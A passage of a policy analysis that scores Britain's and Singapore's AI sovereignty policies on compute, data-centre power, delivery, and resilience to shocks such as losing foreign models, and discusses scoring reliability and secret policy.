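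Under the covenant, "exceptionally strategic" data centres may generate their own electricity while they wait for a grid connection, for example with gas turbines. This is deliberate and probably the quickest way to get chips running, so it partly hedges against grid delays, but it makes clean power harder to achieve. Data centres use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity, and their consumption is likely to quadruple by 2030. The −2 therefore stands, and the conflict goes on the list.

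The target may be too high. Alexander (2026) mapped the sector in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* and found that much of today's capacity is unused. Some of the empty space is presumably unsuitable for AI chips, which need far more power and cooling per rack than ordinary servers. But if the government knew how much of it could be converted, it could plan for fewer new sites.

Public compute is a much smaller problem. The government wants to increase it from 21 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) to 420 by 2030. The 21 exaflops figure matches what Isambard-AI's chips can do together in 8-bit arithmetic under ideal conditions, at about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each. At that rate, the target would take roughly 106,000 such chips. At two kilowatts a chip, including cooling, they would draw about 210 megawatts, or 3.5% of the planned 6 GW. Newer chips would need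 less. Ministers could therefore cut the commercial target substantially and still meet the public one, which matters more for sovereign capability.

### Promises and delivery

By January 2026 the UK government had met 38 of the 50 actions in its AI plan, according to its own count in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The count gives small and large actions equal weight, so the details of a few large ones are more informative.

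**Compute.** The government had committed to increase Cambridge's supercomputing capacity sixfold by spring 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). In April, Narayan still listed only Dawn at Cambridge. Zenith has since been added, so the expansion has at least begun, perhaps a little late.

The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) found that ARCHER2, Britain's main supercomputer for general science, was due to close 13 months before its Edinburgh replacement could be switched on. The auditors blamed officials for acting too slowly and for having no overall computing strategy until recently. Between November 2023 and July 2025, the main research funding body also refused to let any infrastructure project bring its spending forward, although it knew that others were running late.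 It underspent by £81 million, or 18%.

The same auditors praised the National Quantum Computing Centre, where officials adapted their procedures to move quickly. The centre has at least £287 million over ten years, much longer than the usual spending period. So the British state can deliver advanced computing projects when it plans and funds them over a long enough period.

**Growth zones.** The government said in 2025 that the North East zone was set to attract up to £20 billion. A freedom of information request by Spotlight on Corruption, the campaign group that published *Zoned Out* (2026), revealed that this was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money. EuropeanPowell points out in *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026) that ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the zone existed.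 EuropeanPowell advised on *Zoned Out*, so the two sources are not independent.

Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports that a Guardian investigation found an £8.2 billion datacentre scheme in Scotland had misrepresented how it would get as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. Together, these cases are a good reason to discount the £68 billion in pledges heavily.

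**Skills.** The global talent fund was meant to attract scientists as the United States cut research funding. Onwurah told the Commons that by June 2026 the government had announced just 18 researchers.

### Three shocks to British policy

If the United Kingdom lost access to foreign frontier models for six months, Isambard-AI could run dozens of copies of a large open-weight model. But no published rule gives a hospital or ministry priority on it, and there is no published drill. British dependence is also growing in cyber defence, where the premium is largest. Two pilots of frontier AI in government cyber defence have helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible vulnerabilities, and in October the government decided to extend the programme. That is a good use of the technology, but it makes a tested fallback more urgent. The loss of foreign models therefore goes on the list.

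If no new chips arrived for two years, existing public machines would keep running, and the government could ration time on them. The Edinburgh supercomputer would probably open late, and the government would miss its 2030 target. That would be a serious delay, but essential services could continue, so the policy passes this test.

**If progress came three years early**, and models reached in 2027 what officials expected for 2030, the institute could adapt fastest because it is already testing the newest generation. The rest of the policy would lag. The Edinburgh site would not be open, and Parliament might still be debating how to report incidents that were already happening. The October package includes planning for emergencies involving AI agents, which could become a hedge once it is funded and tested in a drill. For now, this shock also goes on the list of those without a hedge.

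Britain therefore has four open problems. It has no legal power over frontier developers, its data-centre growth conflicts with clean, affordable power, it has no tested fallback for a long cut-off, and its plans are too slow for the progress its own ministers warn about.

### Singapore

Singapore has narrower goals. Its National AI Strategy 2.0, from December 2023, aims for excellence in selected areas and wide use of AI across the economy. The government is not trying to build a frontier model. Its policy assumes that foreign developers will keep improving their models and that someone will always be willing to supply them to Singapore.

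Singapore's spending matches those goals fairly well. The 2024 budget provided more than S$1 billion over five years for AI compute, talent and industry. In January 2026 the government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030. SEA-LION and the cloud subsidies for companies together account for S$220 million. Responsibility is also clear, since Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced in the 2026 budget that he would chair a new National AI Council.

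Singapore's electricity policy is also more consistent than Britain's. Singapore largely stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much power, and it has rationed capacity since. Its 2024 roadmap promised at least 300 megawatts more. Growth in data centres still limits the power available to other users, so it scores −1 on clean, affordable power. But officials work out how much load the grid can carry before they offer data centres more capacity.

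Singapore uses both American and Chinese suppliers throughout its AI policy. In 2023 officials awarded 80 megawatts of data-centre capacity to four bidders: Equinix and Microsoft from the United States, GDS from China, and a partnership between Australia's AirTrunk and TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. SEA-LION has been built on both American and Chinese base models, and Singapore has joined the American-led Pax Silica. This matches what Chatham House calls hedging.

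Whether this is a hedge under the rule depends on which loss it is supposed to cover.

- **Deliberate:** partly. The pattern is too consistent to be an accident, but SEA-LION's developers seem to have chosen Qwen mainly for its performance in Asian languages, and the published strategy does not describe it as insurance against an American cut-off.
- **Costed:** partly. Each programme has a budget, but none has a published cost for keeping a fallback ready.
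- **Usable in time:** for routine language work, probably. The Qwen-based version of SEA-LION has 32 billion parameters, which take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. Two H100s could hold a copy comfortably, so Singapore's 320 public H100s could run about 160 copies. Companies that depend on American clouds would need somewhere else to go.

Singapore therefore has some initial protection against losing American models, but none against losing chips, because the American and Chinese models it uses both run mainly on Nvidia hardware there. Its ties to each country can also endanger its ties to the other. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. If the United States made access to chips conditional on giving up Chinese models or data-centre operators, relying on both countries would no longer protect Singapore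 and would make its policy contradictory.

Singapore's choice of niches is more of a bet than a hedge. Its work on Southeast Asian languages is useful only while foreign models handle them badly, so SEA-LION could become unnecessary if AI progress speeds up greatly. Testing tools are a safer choice, because customers need them whichever developer is ahead. They would also help Singapore check a replacement model quickly.

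Singapore's list has two open problems: no tested fallback for a long cut-off and too few public chips for a long shortage. Much faster AI progress would hurt SEA-LION, but companies and public services could adopt the better models. Singapore also has fewer goals than Britain, so its shorter list doesn't mean that it is twice as coherent.

### Changing one score and one forecast

The most disputed British score is the −1 for the growth zones' effect on sovereign capability. A minister could argue for +1, because data centres in Britain are subject to British law and create local expertise. Critics could argue for −2, because American companies will run much of the new capacity and take up scarce grid connections that domestic firms need.

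If the score rises from −1 to +1, as in the minister's version, Britain still has four open problems, because −1 was not low enough to count as one. If it falls to −2, as in the critics' version, Britain has five. The average of the 24 scores changes little, from 0.54 to 0.63 in the minister's version and to 0.50 in the critics'.

Changing the forecast matters more. If progress is slow and the frontier premium small, as in Carnegie's "Adopt for Advantage" scenario, a six-month cut-off would be only a nuisance, because Britain could download a model almost as good as the one it had lost and run it with any cloud company that had spare chips. The test of much faster progress would no longer be relevant, and a supercomputer that opened in 2028 would still be useful. The only remaining problems would be the missing law and the electricity conflict.

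Britain's list therefore falls from four problems to two, although its scores stay the same. Two analysts could agree on every cell of the matrix and still disagree about British policy because their forecasts for AI differ. Anyone who publishes a verdict should also state the forecast it depends on.

### Comparing two scorers

Two people should agree on the goals and instruments before scoring, because someone who split public compute into three rows would get a different matrix. They should then score each country independently, using the same documents up to the same date. For each cell, they should write down a reason and a source before seeing the other's score.

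The percentage of matching cells overstates agreement when many of the scores are obvious zeros, as ten of Britain's 24 are. Weighted kappa is a better measure because it compares the scorers' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose the second scorer matches the first on 16 of the British cells, differs by one point on seven and differs by two points on one. Squaring the differences gives large ones more weight, and the average squared difference is (7 × 1 + 1 × 4) ÷ 24, or 0.46. If both scorers' marks have the same average and spread, pairing them at random would give an average squared difference of about 1.83. Kappa is then 1 − 0.46 ÷ 1.83, or 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

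Two scorers can have a good kappa and still disagree about something that matters, such as whether a cell is −1 or −2, so they should also compare their lists of open problems. They can settle a disagreement over a fact, such as whether a machine is running, by looking it up. If they differ over a forecast or how to read the scale, they should publish both scores, because averaging −2 and +2 would give 0, which neither of them believes is right.

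### Secret policy and other limits

The method works badly for a government that has just changed its policy. Burnham had been in office for less than five months by early December 2026, so a low mark for delivery partly reflects his predecessors' record. The method also relies on published budgets and on auditors who criticise the government. A government with weak auditors could look more coherent because nobody had documented its failures.

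Secret security policy is the most serious problem for this kind of assessment. The British government has cited national security in refusing to list its sovereign capabilities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Its intelligence agencies might already have stored models, reserved chips and practised the switch. They might also have a private understanding with Washington about access. Either would remove or shrink one of Britain's four problems, but an outside analyst would still count that problem. Singapore could have similar arrangements. A government could also hint at secret preparations that don't exist.

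Secrecy has a drawback even if the preparations are real. Onwurah told the Commons that China and Russia probably already know Britain's weaknesses quite well, while British start-ups need to know which technologies the government intends to support. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that her committee wants an "over-arching plan" for sovereignty. A public plan could name the services that must survive a cut-off and how quickly they must recover, without identifying the machines or models behind them.

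A body with security clearance could check the rest. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee already examines the intelligence agencies in private. It could examine a fallback the same way and publish only whether it passed each part of the hedge test and when staff last practised using it. Without such a check, analysts should mark a secret capability as unknown and give the verdict both with and without it.
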